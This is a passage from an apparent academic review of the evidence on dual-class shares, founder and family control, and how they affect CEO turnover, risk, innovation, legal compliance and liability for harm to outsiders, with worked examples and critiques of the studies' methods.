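If unequal votes entrench founders, we would expect dual-class CEOs to keep their jobs longer, but Adams and Ferreira found no clear evidence that they do. They estimated how long a CEO could expect to stay in the job during a company's first ten years after listing, allowing for those still in the post when the data ended. CEOs could expect to stay 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among founder CEOs, the difference was only seven weeks. Founder CEOs lasted 1.12 years longer than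 other CEOs, so being a founder seems to matter much more than having unequal votes.

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, at first appear to contradict this. They matched 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar companies that had equal votes. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. The difference came from takeovers, since buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others. Apart from takeovers, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups, even though dual-class chief executives had three times the voting power on average. Poor performance also led to a similar proportion of departures in each group.

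These results are good evidence that dual-class boards replace chief executives. They are weaker evidence against entrenchment in general, because takeovers are one of the main ways shareholders can remove a controller, and Adams and Ferreira's method leaves them out. It treats a chief executive whose company disappears as someone whose departure date is unknown. A founder can also step down as chief executive but keep the votes, so control doesn't change hands.

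In theory, unequal votes could make a change of control easier. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) consider a founder who knows more than a potential buyer about the company's value. With equal votes, the buyer needs a large block of the founder's shares to gain control, and the founder may hold out for too high a price. With unequal votes, fewer shares have to change hands, so there is less to bargain over. The lower takeover rate among the dual-class companies that Aran and colleagues studied doesn't fit this prediction, at least for recent technology listings.

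### Direct evidence on risk

Few studies measure how much risk dual-class companies take. Xu (2021), in *Do Excess Control Rights Benefit Creditors?*, found that American dual-class companies took less operational and financial risk than similar companies with equal votes. They also borrowed more cheaply, which suggests that lenders considered them safer. Xu argues that insiders want the company to survive so they can keep enjoying the private benefits of control. In an earlier working paper, *Incentives vs. Control* (2004), Gompers and co-authors linked insiders' votes to lower investment and slower sales growth, and their ownership to more aggressive strategies.

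Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) found the opposite in 142 companies that adopted unequal votes between 1978 and 1998. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, the main shareholders, often founding families, had an average stake of 47% beforehand. In companies where insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, earnings became more volatile and shares became more sensitive to the market. Both rose from below the industry's usual level to about that level, probably because the owners had less of their wealth at stake and no longer needed to be so cautious.

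The two findings are compatible if controllers are cautious both because their wealth is concentrated and because they want to keep their post. Selling shares weakens the first reason, but the second remains. Neither study provides much evidence about how a founder with a costly personal aim would behave.

Caution can also increase some risks. Kim and Michaely found that mature dual-class companies were slower to cut investment and jobs in bad times and appeared, from their share returns, to be more exposed to economy-wide risk. A controller who avoids change by keeping a failing division open leaves the company more exposed in a recession.

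All of these studies measure risk to people who finance the company. Even that evidence is thin for the founder-led technology companies that now make up most of the value of dual-class listings. Adams and Ferreira list the relation between voting structures and volatility among the open research questions.

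## Research spending and patents

Research costs money for years before anyone can tell whether it has worked, so research spending should depend more than most spending on how secure the person in charge feels. A founder or family with enough votes to block their own dismissal can wait for results, but they can also stop trying to invent anything.

### Protection can help or hurt

Suppose a hired chief executive owns 2% of a company. The executive can improve an existing product, which would add $60 million to the company's value, or develop a new one, which would add $100 million on average. The new product has a 50% chance of looking like a failure for the first two years, compared with 10% for the improvement. If the executive does neither, results have an 80% chance of disappointing. The board can't tell a slow start from a real failure, so it dismisses the executive whenever results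 disappoint, and dismissal costs the executive $5 million. The table shows the executive's average gain in millions of dollars, before counting the effort each project takes.

| | Board can dismiss them | Board can't dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| New product | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Improved product | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0 − 4.0 = −4.0 | 0 |

An executive who fears dismissal improves the existing product. One whose job is safe develops the new product if they put the burden of the effort at less than $2 million. If they put it at $2.5 million for either project, they do neither, while an executive who fears dismissal still improves the existing product.

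An owner with 20% of the company would develop the new product in all of these cases, because their share of its value is $20 million. Protection therefore matters most when the person in charge owns little of the company, which is also when it is most likely to make them idle.

There is good evidence that pressure from investors makes research more cautious. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, compared large listed and unlisted American companies from 1997 to 2008. Listed companies' patents relied more on the companies' existing knowledge, and fewer were in fields new to them. The difference was larger for listed companies that were more exposed to hostile takeovers, had more short-term investors, or let their chief executives sell shares sooner. But an earlier study that Gao and colleagues cite found that listed companies had more patents and citations, so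 pressure may change the direction of research without reducing the amount.

### Why the measures disagree

Spending, patent counts and citations can rank the same companies differently. Take two invented companies of the same size:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $100 million | $70 million |
| Patents | 50 | 49 |
| Citations per patent | 10 | 6 |
| Total citations | 500 | 294 |

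Company B spends 30% less on research than Company A and still has almost as many patents, so it gets 40% more patents per dollar. But its patents matter less, and it gets 16% fewer citations per dollar. A researcher could therefore accurately call B either more or less efficient than A, depending on the measure.

A few companies also have a large effect on the averages. In the sample of S&P 500 companies in *Economic and Technological Importance of Innovations in Large Family and Founder Firms* (Block, Miller and colleagues, 2013), companies obtained an average of 106 patents a year, but the median was 24. The average number of citations was seven times the median.

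### Patents after a founder's death

Research spending did not clearly change when companies in Fitzgerald's study lost their founder. Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, likewise found no evidence that founders spent more on research. But using sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1979 and 2002, they estimated that replacing a founder with a professional manager reduced a company's citation-weighted patents by 43.8%, after accounting for any change in research spending.

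Fitzgerald's estimate of the fall in innovation was only about 10%, but it used a different measure and included illnesses. A founder with a long illness may have become less effective before leaving, which would make the fall at departure look smaller. On the other hand, Fitzgerald studied more than 200 founders. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) found 449 deaths of chief executives in office at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which only 152 were sudden. At that rate, about 110 chief executives would have died suddenly during the period that Lee and colleagues cover, and not all of them would have been founders or run companies with patents. With so few cases, one or two very inventive companies could change the result a lot. A fall is likely, but it may well be much smaller than 44%.

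Founder-led companies also had more patents of both the highest and the lowest quality, and more that explored unfamiliar technology. This fits the evidence that founders widen the spread of results. Unlike share volatility, the spread in patent quality doesn't depend on how much the company borrows. The risk is mostly to shareholders, since a worthless patent wastes money but rarely hurts anyone outside the company.

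Part of the fall came from inventors leaving after the founder's death. Many of them moved to more innovative companies, according to *From the iPad and the iPhone to a… watch. What happened?*, a summary from Hong Kong Baptist University. If they kept inventing there, the economy lost less than the company did.

Founders may also do better because they understand the technology. Cummings and Knott (2018), in *Outside CEOs and innovation*, found that companies got less from their research under chief executives hired from outside, and suggested that these executives often lack the technical expertise to manage it. Bostan and Mian (2019), in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation*, found that companies had more patents and citations when the chief executive was an inventor. This was true even among founder-led companies, so being a founder can't be the whole explanation. Companies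 led by inventors also tolerated failure better. Hiring an engineer as chief executive might therefore restore some of what a company loses when its founder dies.

Evidence from large companies also suggests that who runs a company matters more than who owns it. Block, Miller and colleagues followed 248 S&P 500 companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing each company with itself in other years and adjusting for research spending. Companies had 22% more patent citations when a founder was chief executive or chair, and 32% fewer when a founder's relative held one of those posts. The size of a founder's stake made no clear difference. The 22% may be too high, because the sample includes only companies that were in the index in July 2003. It therefore includes founder-led companies whose inventions in the 1990s made them large enough to join, but probably omits those whose inventions failed.

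### Families spend less, but do they invent less?

Families who want to limit risk and keep control have reason to avoid research. It is less predictable than investment in buildings and machinery, lenders can't easily seize its results, and it may require outside investors and experts. *Investment policy in family controlled firms* (Anderson, Duru and Reeb, 2012) found that family firms put less money into long-term investment than companies with dispersed owners and preferred physical assets to research. *R&D investments in family and founder firms* (Block, 2012) found that research spending fell with family ownership and rose with ownership by a lone founder. It also found that lone founders' companies got more out of each dollar of research.

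The gap persists in industries where research matters most. Research on technology companies, summarised by Rice University's business school, Rice Business, found that families with at least 20% of the votes invested less in research than other owners did. The researchers attribute this to families protecting the non-financial benefits of control. According to *Exploratory innovation* (2025), the same work found that these families became more willing to invest in research when profits fell, perhaps because they would lose control anyway if the company failed.

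Family firms can spend less on research without innovating less if they choose projects carefully. In *Doing more with less* (2015), Duran, Kammerlander and colleagues combined 108 studies from 42 countries and concluded that family firms spent less on research but produced more innovation than other firms. Both differences were larger when the chief executive came from a later generation of the family. Family firms still run by their founder spent more and produced less innovation than other firms, which surprised the researchers.

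The claim that family firms get more innovation from less research spending is probably wrong. Block, Hansen and Steinmetz (2023), in *Are Family Firms Doing More Innovation Output With Less Innovation Input?*, repeated the original analysis and got the same results. They then enlarged the sample to 290 papers, adjusted for the age of the companies and used a method better suited to papers that report several related results. In this stronger analysis, family firms spent only slightly less on research, and their innovation output was no different from that of other companies.

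Families can differ widely even when the average is zero. The S&P 500 study found fewer citations when relatives ran the company, whereas Duran and colleagues found the greatest output under later generations. Their results for founders also conflict, but those results cover different kinds of companies. The S&P 500 study counted a company as a founder's only if no relatives were involved, while Duran and colleagues studied founders of family firms.

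### Exploring to reduce risk

A family that can't sell its shares without losing control could reduce its risk by taking the company into new lines of business. *Exploratory innovation* tests whether families use research to prepare for that diversification. It covers 3,391 listed American companies between 1998 and 2010. It counts a patent as exploratory if at least 60% of its citations are to work other than the company's recent patents and the sources those patents cited.

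Companies in which a family or individual entrepreneur was the largest shareholder, with at least 20% of the votes, filed about 0.21 more exploratory patents a year than similar companies, a difference equal to 37% of the overall average of 0.56. The difference appeared only among companies with a single line of business, where a family has the most to gain from adding another, and was larger among older companies. Companies with at least one exploratory patent also had steadier profits and share prices. Research in unfamiliar fields may therefore make a family's wealth safer in the long run, even though it looks like the boldest kind of research.

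Only 16 of the 788 family-controlled companies changed between family and nonfamily control, so the 37% mostly reflects differences between companies. The researchers therefore used state divorce law as an instrument for family ownership. Under community property rules, the poorer spouse receives more in a divorce, which gives the richer one less reason to build up family assets. Family ownership was lower in states with these rules, and the variation in family ownership predicted by the rules was still associated with more exploratory patents.

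California has community property rules, and Silicon Valley is inventive for many reasons unrelated to divorce. This should hide the effect rather than create it, because it makes states with less family ownership look more inventive. A more serious objection is that divorce law may affect research directly. For example, a chief executive who expects to lose half the gains from a risky project in a divorce may not pursue it. The finding also concerns only the direction of research. A patent in an unfamiliar field may be worthless, so family firms could explore more and still receive fewer citations.

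Family companies may innovate less when the family dominates the board. In *Excess control of family board seats and corporate innovation*, Chen, Li and colleagues studied Chinese companies where the family's control of board seats was out of proportion to its stake, a gap similar to the wedge between votes and ownership. The larger this excess, the less the companies spent on research, the less innovation they produced and the less they produced for the money spent. They also took less risk, had more trouble raising funds and had poorer access to specialist knowledge. These are correlations, and a family might fill the board with relatives because the business needs little outside expertise. But the results for spending, output and efficiency agree, which is rare in this literature.

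### Unequal votes and inventive insiders

Companies that expect to invent a lot may be more likely to choose unequal voting rights. Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual-class share structure and innovation*, tried to account for this by matching dual-class companies with others that had similar protection against takeovers. They also adjusted for patents pending when each company listed and those it filed soon afterwards. Companies with a larger gap between insiders' votes and their ownership had more patents, better patents and more output per dollar of research.

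The benefit was concentrated in companies that were short of funds and in highly competitive industries. The first result is plausible because unequal votes matter most to a founder whose company must sell shares to raise money. The second is plausible because in a competitive industry, as in the race between AI labs, an idle company soon loses customers, so managers have a reason to keep trying even if shareholders can't dismiss them.

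The benefit also depended on having inventive insiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation*, an earlier summary by the same researchers, describes how they looked for executives named as inventors on patents. American law requires a named inventor to have contributed to the invention, so being named is better evidence of involvement than a large research budget. Dual-class executives were named on more and better patents. This may be because inventive founders are keener to secure voting control, and the result gives no reason to expect that extra votes would make an uninventive insider inventive.

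The advantage disappeared within ten years of listing in the published paper, but after about five in the earlier summary. The exact figure evidently depends on the data and method. Kim and Michaely also found that dual-class companies fell behind other companies in innovation as they matured, so the decline itself seems fairly well established. More patents did not necessarily make a company more valuable. In the earlier summary, dual-class companies were worth less overall, and better innovation made up for only part of the loss.

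*The innovation effect of dual-class shares* (Cao, Leng and colleagues, 2020) studied 362 dual-class companies using patents from 1976 to 2006. It found a positive effect on innovation in high-tech sectors, in industries where innovation is difficult, and in companies that faced a greater threat of takeover or relied heavily on selling shares. The result for companies that relied on selling shares fits Baran and colleagues' finding about companies short of funds. Cao and colleagues conclude that protection lets managers take a long view, and the stronger effect under threat of takeover supports this. But many dual-class companies of that period were family and media businesses, so the high-tech result must come from a minority of the sample.

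### When regulators banned unequal votes

Companies choose their own voting structure, which makes its effects hard to isolate, but researchers can get around this problem by studying a ban. In the early 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) refused to list companies whose shares carried unequal votes, while the American Stock Exchange (AMEX) and the market run by the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) generally allowed them. The NYSE began to relax its policy in 1984, and the NASD later moved to restrict unequal votes. In July 1988, the SEC adopted a rule against unequal votes on all three markets, but a court struck it down in 1990.

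Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) used these events to study what happens when companies lose the option, in *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*. In a 2022 working paper, Lel and colleagues matched NASD and AMEX companies with NYSE companies of similar size and prospects and compared 1981–1983 with 1984–1990. Research spending at the NASD and AMEX companies fell by 12.5% relative to the NYSE companies. Patents fell by 2.7%, which was borderline statistically significant. Profitability and market value also fell, and asset growth fell by about half.

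Investors had welcomed the prospect of a ban on unequal votes. Over all the events that changed the likelihood of a ban, NASD and AMEX shares rose by a total of 3.9% in response to a greater chance of one. The gains were smaller for technology companies and for companies with more research spending or patents, so investors seemed to think unequal votes were more useful for research. The companies' values later fell, which is strange if investors were right to welcome the ban on average.

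The fall in research spending is also too large for the ban to explain easily. Only 4.7% of the companies had unequal votes. If the ban stopped another 5% from adopting them, and those companies had been spending an average amount on research, they would have had to cut their spending by 250% to lower the overall average by 12.5%, which is impossible. Even if 20% of companies had wanted unequal votes, they would have had to cut their research spending by more than 60%. Managers who lost the option might also have become more cautious, but it is hard to believe that this would halve their companies' growth.

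The comparison also counts the first years after 1984 as part of the period after the change, even though NASD and AMEX companies could still adopt unequal votes then. NYSE companies were gaining the same freedom at the time, so they don't show what would have happened without a change. The smaller companies typical of the NASD may have done worse that decade for unrelated reasons. The study provides some evidence that investors value unequal votes more at research companies, but its long-run estimates are weak evidence that a ban reduces research.

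### How much patents can tell us

The evidence on founders is the strongest of the three, because it includes sudden deaths. It suggests that innovation falls after a founder dies, though by an uncertain amount, and does not show that research spending falls. For family-controlled companies, the best available average estimate shows slightly lower research spending and no difference in innovation output. The more interesting findings are about which relatives are in charge and what kind of research they choose. The dual-class studies agree that some companies have an early advantage, but they have no event comparable to a sudden death, so their results depend on whether matching has removed the differences that led companies to choose unequal votes.

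This evidence would be weaker if patents were a poor measure of innovation. Companies keep some inventions secret, and much valuable software is never patented. Comparing companies within an industry, or one company over time, doesn't solve this problem if a new chief executive changes the company's patent policy. Suppose a founder patents 40% of the company's inventions and a successor patents 25%. Patents would fall by 37.5% even if the company invented as much as before. Such a change could account for most of the 43.8% drop that Lee and colleagues found, although it wouldn't explain why inventors left.

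Patent counts could also understate a loss of inventiveness after a founder leaves, because a founder who relies on secrecy and speed may file few patents, while a successor with a cautious legal department may file many.

The patents in these studies are also old. Those in the sudden-death study date from 2002 or earlier, those in Cao and colleagues' from 2006 or earlier, and those in the divorce-law study from 2010 or earlier. Dual-class listings by founder-led technology companies became common only after that. In 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled that an abstract idea doesn't become patentable just because a computer carries it out, which made many software patents harder to obtain and defend. The same studies repeated on recent software companies would therefore measure a smaller share of those companies' inventions.

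## Compliance with accounting, tax and competition law

Records of law-breaking, like patent counts, miss whatever companies keep secret, and every offender has a reason to hide the offence. Suppose 10% of family firms falsify their accounts and regulators catch 30% of them, while 6% of other companies do so and regulators catch 60%. The records would show violations at 3% of the family firms and 3.6% of the others, so the family firms would look more honest despite cheating more often.

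For most crimes, researchers can compare such records with official estimates of the true rate. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that the US government makes no such estimate for corporate crime. Even very large frauds can stay out of the records for years. According to *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, the SEC's inspector general concluded that its staff had ample information to justify a full investigation of Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a Ponzi scheme, but never opened one.

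### Separating violations from detection

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of violation and the chance of detection separately. Dai, in *The Dual-Edged Role of Family Control in Accounting Misconduct*, studied listed Japanese companies from 2015 to 2022 and counted a company as a family firm if the founding family held at least 5% of the shares. In an ordinary regression, which assumes that companies with no recorded misconduct committed none, family firms appeared less likely to falsify their accounts. Dai then estimated misconduct and detection separately with a second model.

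The data contain only the product of the cheating and detection rates, so separating them requires factors that affect one but not the other. Dai assumed that a collapse in the share price can prompt an investigation but can't have influenced an earlier decision to cheat. Rapid growth or heavy debt may give managers a reason to cheat without making detection more likely.

With this model, the result reversed. Family firms were more likely to commit misconduct and much less likely to have it detected. The table shows what the estimates would imply if 5% of other companies committed misconduct and half of those cases were detected, treating commission and detection as independent.

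| | Commit misconduct | Chance of detection | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies (assumed) | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Family firms (implied) | 70% | 3% | 2.2% |

The estimate that 70% of listed Japanese family firms falsify their accounts is hard to believe. Very different pairs of numbers can have nearly the same product, so the model's estimate depends heavily on the assumptions used to separate them. Dai also had to leave out adjustments for industry and year for the model to produce an estimate. The reversal is a good reason to distrust the ordinary regression, but weak evidence that family firms falsify their accounts more often.

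A related result is more plausible. Family firms with more relatives on the board were less likely to have misconduct detected, but there was no clear difference in the model's estimates of how often they committed it. Employees and independent directors may well hesitate to report someone whose relatives run the board.

### Founders and the SEC

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1996) studied companies that had faced SEC enforcement over their accounts. According to *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, they found that founder CEOs were more likely to misstate earnings. But those founders may simply have faced closer scrutiny.

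The SEC seems to watch founder CEOs more closely. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* used freedom of information requests to obtain records of investigations that the SEC had not made public. The records covered S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2016. The average company had a 4.4% chance of coming under investigation in a given year, and having a founder CEO raised that chance by 0.8 percentage points, or 18%.

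The extra investigations did not lead to more enforcement actions, and founder-led companies were no more likely to make accounting corrections that reduced past profits. Shareholders were also less likely to sue them. If the SEC investigates 5.2% of founder-led companies and 4.4% of others, and takes action against the same proportion of each group, an investigation of a founder-led company is about 15% less likely to end in action. This suggests that the SEC investigates founder-led companies on weaker grounds. It investigated them more often when the founder was powerful or overconfident, or when many people searched for the founder's name on Google, perhaps because famous founders attract more tips. However, enforcement actions are rare, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

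They also examined companies whose founder died or left because of illness, and found that the chance of an investigation fell by 18 percentage points. The average company's chance is only 4.4%, so that can't be a typical effect. The direction of the effect fits their other results, but its size suggests that the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual companies.

Lawsuits offer another check, because plaintiffs rather than regulators decide whom to pursue. Nishikawa studied suits outside securities law, such as those over patents, competition law and injuries. In an average year between 2002 and 2015, 19.5% of the listed companies in her sample faced at least one such suit. After she adjusted for size, growth and share returns, founder-led companies were 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points less likely to face one. Companies whose founder stepped down during the period were 4.6 to 6 percentage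 points less likely to face one before the handover than after it.

A lawsuit doesn't prove a violation, and patent holders in particular have reason to sue companies that can afford to pay. A company may also become a more attractive target as it matures, whoever runs it. These results count against the idea that founders are unusually careless about the law, but they don't show that founders obey it better.

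### Penalties in an American database

*Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022) combines records of official penalties from Violation Tracker, a database compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First, with governance data on 2,844 listed American companies outside finance, starting in 2007. Companies with a founder CEO paid less in total penalties than other companies, and those run by a descendant of the founder paid more. Neither group differed clearly from other companies in the number of violations.

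Safety and environmental breaches made up about 80% of these violations, while financial and competition offences together made up less than 2%. A founder could therefore have a good record in this database and still publish misleading accounts.

The database also provides a rare test of dual-class companies, which had fewer violations and lower penalties than others. The paper's discussion at one point describes this relation as positive, but it is negative in every version of the regressions in the paper's tables. According to Eugster and colleagues, the dual-class companies in their data are those where the founder's descendants and their associates have at least 5% of the votes and a seat on the board. The result therefore concerns family companies and may not apply to lone founders whose shares carry ten votes each.

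Penalties also rose with the chief executive's own shareholding. This fits poorly with one explanation of the dual-class result, that secure control makes people law-abiding, because a large stake also makes a chief executive more secure.

Solomon's *The Quality of Information Provided by Dual-Class Firms* found that dual-class companies' financial reports predicted changes in future earnings better than other companies' reports did, even though controllers with extra votes have less to fear from angry shareholders. Solomon suggests that founders offer investors better information in exchange for those votes. But steadier businesses would also have more predictable earnings, so this is only indirect evidence of honest reporting.

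### Families as owners and as managers

Agrawal and Chadha (2005) studied American companies that restated their earnings, that is, corrected accounts they had already published. As Eugster and colleagues report, restatements were more likely when the chief executive belonged to the founding family. They were less likely when the board or its audit committee included an independent director with financial expertise. Such a director should be better at finding errors, which on its own would lead to more restatements, so the lower likelihood suggests that these companies made fewer errors. The result for founding families is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either more errors or more willingness to correct them.

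Family ownership may do more to prevent misconduct than family management. *Corporate Misconduct and Subsequent Consequences in Family Firms* (Chen and Yin, 2024) found that family ownership tended to restrain misconduct in S&P 500 companies, particularly where the family had hired an outsider as chief executive. A family with a large stake has good reason to watch a hired manager and can dismiss one who breaks the law, but it may find it harder to watch or dismiss a relative. The higher penalties at companies run by descendants fit this explanation.

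Chen and Yin also found that investors reacted less badly when family firms disclosed penalties than when other firms did, and that family firms' credit ratings suffered less. Investors and rating agencies may see an offence by a family firm as a lapse rather than a habit. Since family firms seem to lose less financially when they are caught, fear of the market's reaction is unlikely to explain why they offend less.

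Studies from China show that compliance depends on the kind of family firm. Shi, Connelly and Li (2022), in *Excess control rights in family firms*, studied 2,516 listed companies between 2003 and 2014 and counted a company as an offender if the securities regulator found it guilty of a violation. They found that votes beyond what an owner's stake justified helped to prevent misconduct when a family held them, compared with when other owners did. The effect was stronger if a family member chaired the board or the family was well known.

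Shi and colleagues argue that extra votes help a family restrain its managers, whereas the usual prediction is that a wide gap between votes and ownership encourages abuse. But the same votes could also help a family hide an offence from the regulator, and we can't tell from convictions alone whether the family prevented offences or concealed them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Historical ownership of family firms and corporate fraud*, found that Chinese family firms that had once belonged to the state committed more fraud than those founded by entrepreneurs. The former state firms also had lower profits, surplus workers and inefficient investments, so their managers had more to conceal. Some of these problems probably predate family control, which would make them a selection effect. A Chinese sample with many former state firms would make family control look worse than one made up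 mostly of firms founded by entrepreneurs.

### Cartels in Italy

A family can conceal false accounts within its company, but the other members of a cartel know about it and can report it. Price-fixing cases should therefore depend less than accounting cases on how secretive each company is. *Corporate Ownership and Antitrust Violations* (Amore and Marzano, 2019) compares 205 companies that faced cases closed by the Italian competition authority between 2000 and 2015 with 4,990 companies in the same narrow industries. Of the 205, 170 faced cases about agreements between competitors. The paper counts a company as a family firm if a family held at least half of its shares, or at least a quarter if it was listed.

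The authority pursued 2.8% of the family firms and 6.3% of the others. After adjusting for size, age, debt, location and conditions in the industry, Amore and Marzano found that family firms were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to face a case; the average across all observations was 1.9%. The gap between family firms and the others narrowed to 0.8 points when they compared companies only within the same industry and year. About a third of the cases ended without a fine, so a case doesn't always mean the company broke the law.

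Family firms had a much better record than subsidiaries of foreign multinationals, but no better than companies owned by the state or by cooperatives.

#### A change in inheritance rules

To find out whether family control caused the difference, Amore and Marzano used a reform of Italian inheritance law. The law reserves parts of an estate for the owner's spouse and children. An owner with a spouse and *n* children, where *n* is at least two, can leave any one child at most

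$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

of the family's wealth. The quarter is what the owner can give away freely, and the rest is the child's equal share of the half reserved for the children. One child can therefore receive 50% if there are two children, 42% if there are three and 33% if there are six. This makes it hard to pass on a controlling stake intact.

In 2006, Italy introduced Family Pacts, contracts that let owners transfer a business to chosen heirs during their lifetime without following these rules. A notary must draw up the contract, and the state limits the number of notaries in each town based on the town's population and income. The reform should therefore have made family control easier to preserve in places with more notaries. Amore and Marzano used the number of local notaries after the reform as an instrument for family control.

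Family control was more common where there were more notaries, and the variation in family control that this instrument predicted was associated with fewer competition cases. But the estimated effect was a reduction of 10.9 percentage points, about seven times the ordinary estimate, although the paper's text describes it as slightly smaller than that estimate. A reduction that large is implausible when only 1.9% of observations involve a case.

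The instrument also predicts family control rather weakly. Its coefficient is three times its standard error, which corresponds to an F-statistic of about 9, below the usual minimum of 10. The paper's figure of 30 is for the whole first-stage regression, not the instrument alone. Notaries are also concentrated in large cities, where enforcement or competition may have changed after 2006 for other reasons. The reform therefore adds little to the simple comparison, which gives a better estimate of the size of the difference.

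#### Did the authority go easy on families?

If the authority had looked harder at nonfamily companies, it should have brought more weak cases against them, and those cases should have led to fewer or smaller fines. Amore and Marzano found no clear difference between family and nonfamily firms in the likelihood or size of fines. But they had only 205 cases, and their estimate is compatible with family firms being anywhere from about 19 percentage points less likely to be fined to 7 points more likely, so they could easily have missed a moderate bias.

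They also checked whether family firms were better at hiding cartels, in which case the cartels they joined should have lasted longer. The average cartel lasted about 50 months, and the averages with and without family firms differed by less than a month. This is some evidence that family firms were not better at hiding cartels, but the comparison leaves out cartels the authority never discovered.

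#### The biggest employer in town

Amore and Marzano think families avoid cartels to protect their reputation. If so, the effect should be strongest where the family is well known, as with the chocolate maker Ferrero in Alba or the eyewear company Luxottica in Agordo. They measured local prominence by dividing a company's workforce by the population of its home town, and found that the gap between family and nonfamily firms was wider among prominent companies.

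But the gap widened mainly because prominent nonfamily companies faced more cases. The regression implies that a nonfamily company whose workforce equals a tenth of the town's population is 0.8 points more likely to face a case than one whose workforce is tiny relative to the town. Among family companies, the prominent one is 0.1 points less likely to face a case. Prominent family firms were therefore hardly more law-abiding than obscure ones. Reputation might still matter if it offsets some temptation that comes with dominating a town, but the evidence for this is less direct than the paper suggests.

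After an antitrust case, the family's share of top jobs in family firms rose by about 8 percentage points, though the increase faded after two years. Amore and Marzano interpret this as an attempt to restore the company's reputation, but a family that wanted tighter control would also appoint more relatives. Other companies invested more after a case, probably because they faced stiffer competition, but family firms did not increase their investment. They also issued less new equity, which fits their reluctance to dilute control.

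### Tax

Researchers can look for signs of tax avoidance, much of which is legal, by comparing a company's tax payments with its reported profits. The detection problem is less serious here because they don't have to wait for the authorities to catch anyone. Amore and Marzano report that Chen, Chen, Cheng and Shevlin (2010) found that family firms avoided tax less aggressively than other companies, and attributed this to fear that a tax audit would damage the family's reputation.

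If that explanation is right, owners with smaller stakes should be less willing to let their companies avoid tax, because they gain less from it while the damage to their name stays the same. Suppose a scheme would save a company $10 million in tax, and the owner thinks the risk to the family's name is as bad as losing $2 million. An owner with 50% of the company gains $5 million from the scheme and goes ahead, but an owner with 10% gains only $1 million and refuses. Founders and families who use ten-vote shares to keep control with a small stake should therefore be especially reluctant to avoid tax. The same argument applies to any offence that benefits the company but disgraces the owner.

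### Does reputation explain the difference?

The Italian cartel data don't fit this prediction. The likelihood of a case fell steeply as the family's stake rose from 25% to 100%, but it should have risen if the family's concern for reputation were fixed. Families with larger stakes may identify more closely with the company. Ordinary caution could also explain the fall, because a fine hurts a family more when most of its wealth is in one business.

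*Why Private Firms Misbehave* (Asai, Harada and colleagues, 2025), a study of 99,364 small, unlisted Japanese construction companies from 2010 to 2024, gives more reason for doubt. It treated a company as a family firm if its name included the chief executive's surname. These firms were no less likely than others to receive official sanctions for offences such as bid-rigging, bribery, false documents and safety breaches, even though chief executives who share their company's name should have the most to lose from a scandal.

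This comparison has less statistical power than its huge sample would normally give. Asai and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so they could estimate the overall effect only from companies where the chief executive's surname started or stopped matching the company's name, not from those that always carried their owner's name.

They also found that family firms received relatively more sanctions when they were more profitable. A rise of 10 percentage points in return on assets increased a family firm's yearly chance of a sanction by about 0.04 percentage points relative to other companies, or roughly a tenth of the average chance of 0.4%. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain by concern for reputation, since a prosperous family has a reputation to protect and no urgent need to cheat. Success may make families less careful, or a profitable builder may take on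 more projects and so have more chances to break a rule.

A family worried about its reputation may forbid false accounting, or it may repay the missing money and tell nobody. Both responses reduce the number of recorded violations. The Chinese finding that a family's extra votes are associated with fewer convictions, especially when the family is well known, could therefore reflect either obedience or concealment.

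Family firms appear to behave somewhat better than other companies on cartels and tax. This evidence is more informative than the evidence on accounting fraud because concealment by the family explains less of it. Accounting fraud is easier for a controlling family to hide, and studies of it disagree more. Studies that count only recorded offences can't show whether families commit less fraud or hide it better.

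## Harm to outsiders: pollution, injuries and bank failures

Companies can escape paying for harm even when they clearly caused it. A company can't pay out more than it has, and limited liability usually stops victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders. An owner's care toward outsiders therefore depends partly on how much the owner would lose by harming them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

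Suppose a company worth 100 can start a project that has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. On average, society loses 82, because the average gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the average harm is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. But the courts can take only the company, so its sole owner has a 10% chance of losing 100. The owner therefore gains 18 − 10 = 8 on average, and one who cares only about the average goes ahead.

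Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Such a company can lose no more than its assets, however large its liability. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on running it safely.

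The project above also shows the second problem. A safety system that costs 10 and halves the chance of harm would be worth 51 to society but only 6 to the owner, who therefore won't buy it. The owner would buy it under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only if they were careless. Because a careful company would owe nothing, the system would be worth 11 to the owner. But the project would still go ahead, and society would still expect to lose 41, including the cost of the system.

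Insurance could solve the problem, but these companies have little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be 100, and nine tenths of it would pay for losses the owner doesn't bear. If the law required the insurance, the owner would drop the project. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. He also considers safety regulation, criminal penalties, minimum asset requirements, and making parent companies or shareholders liable.

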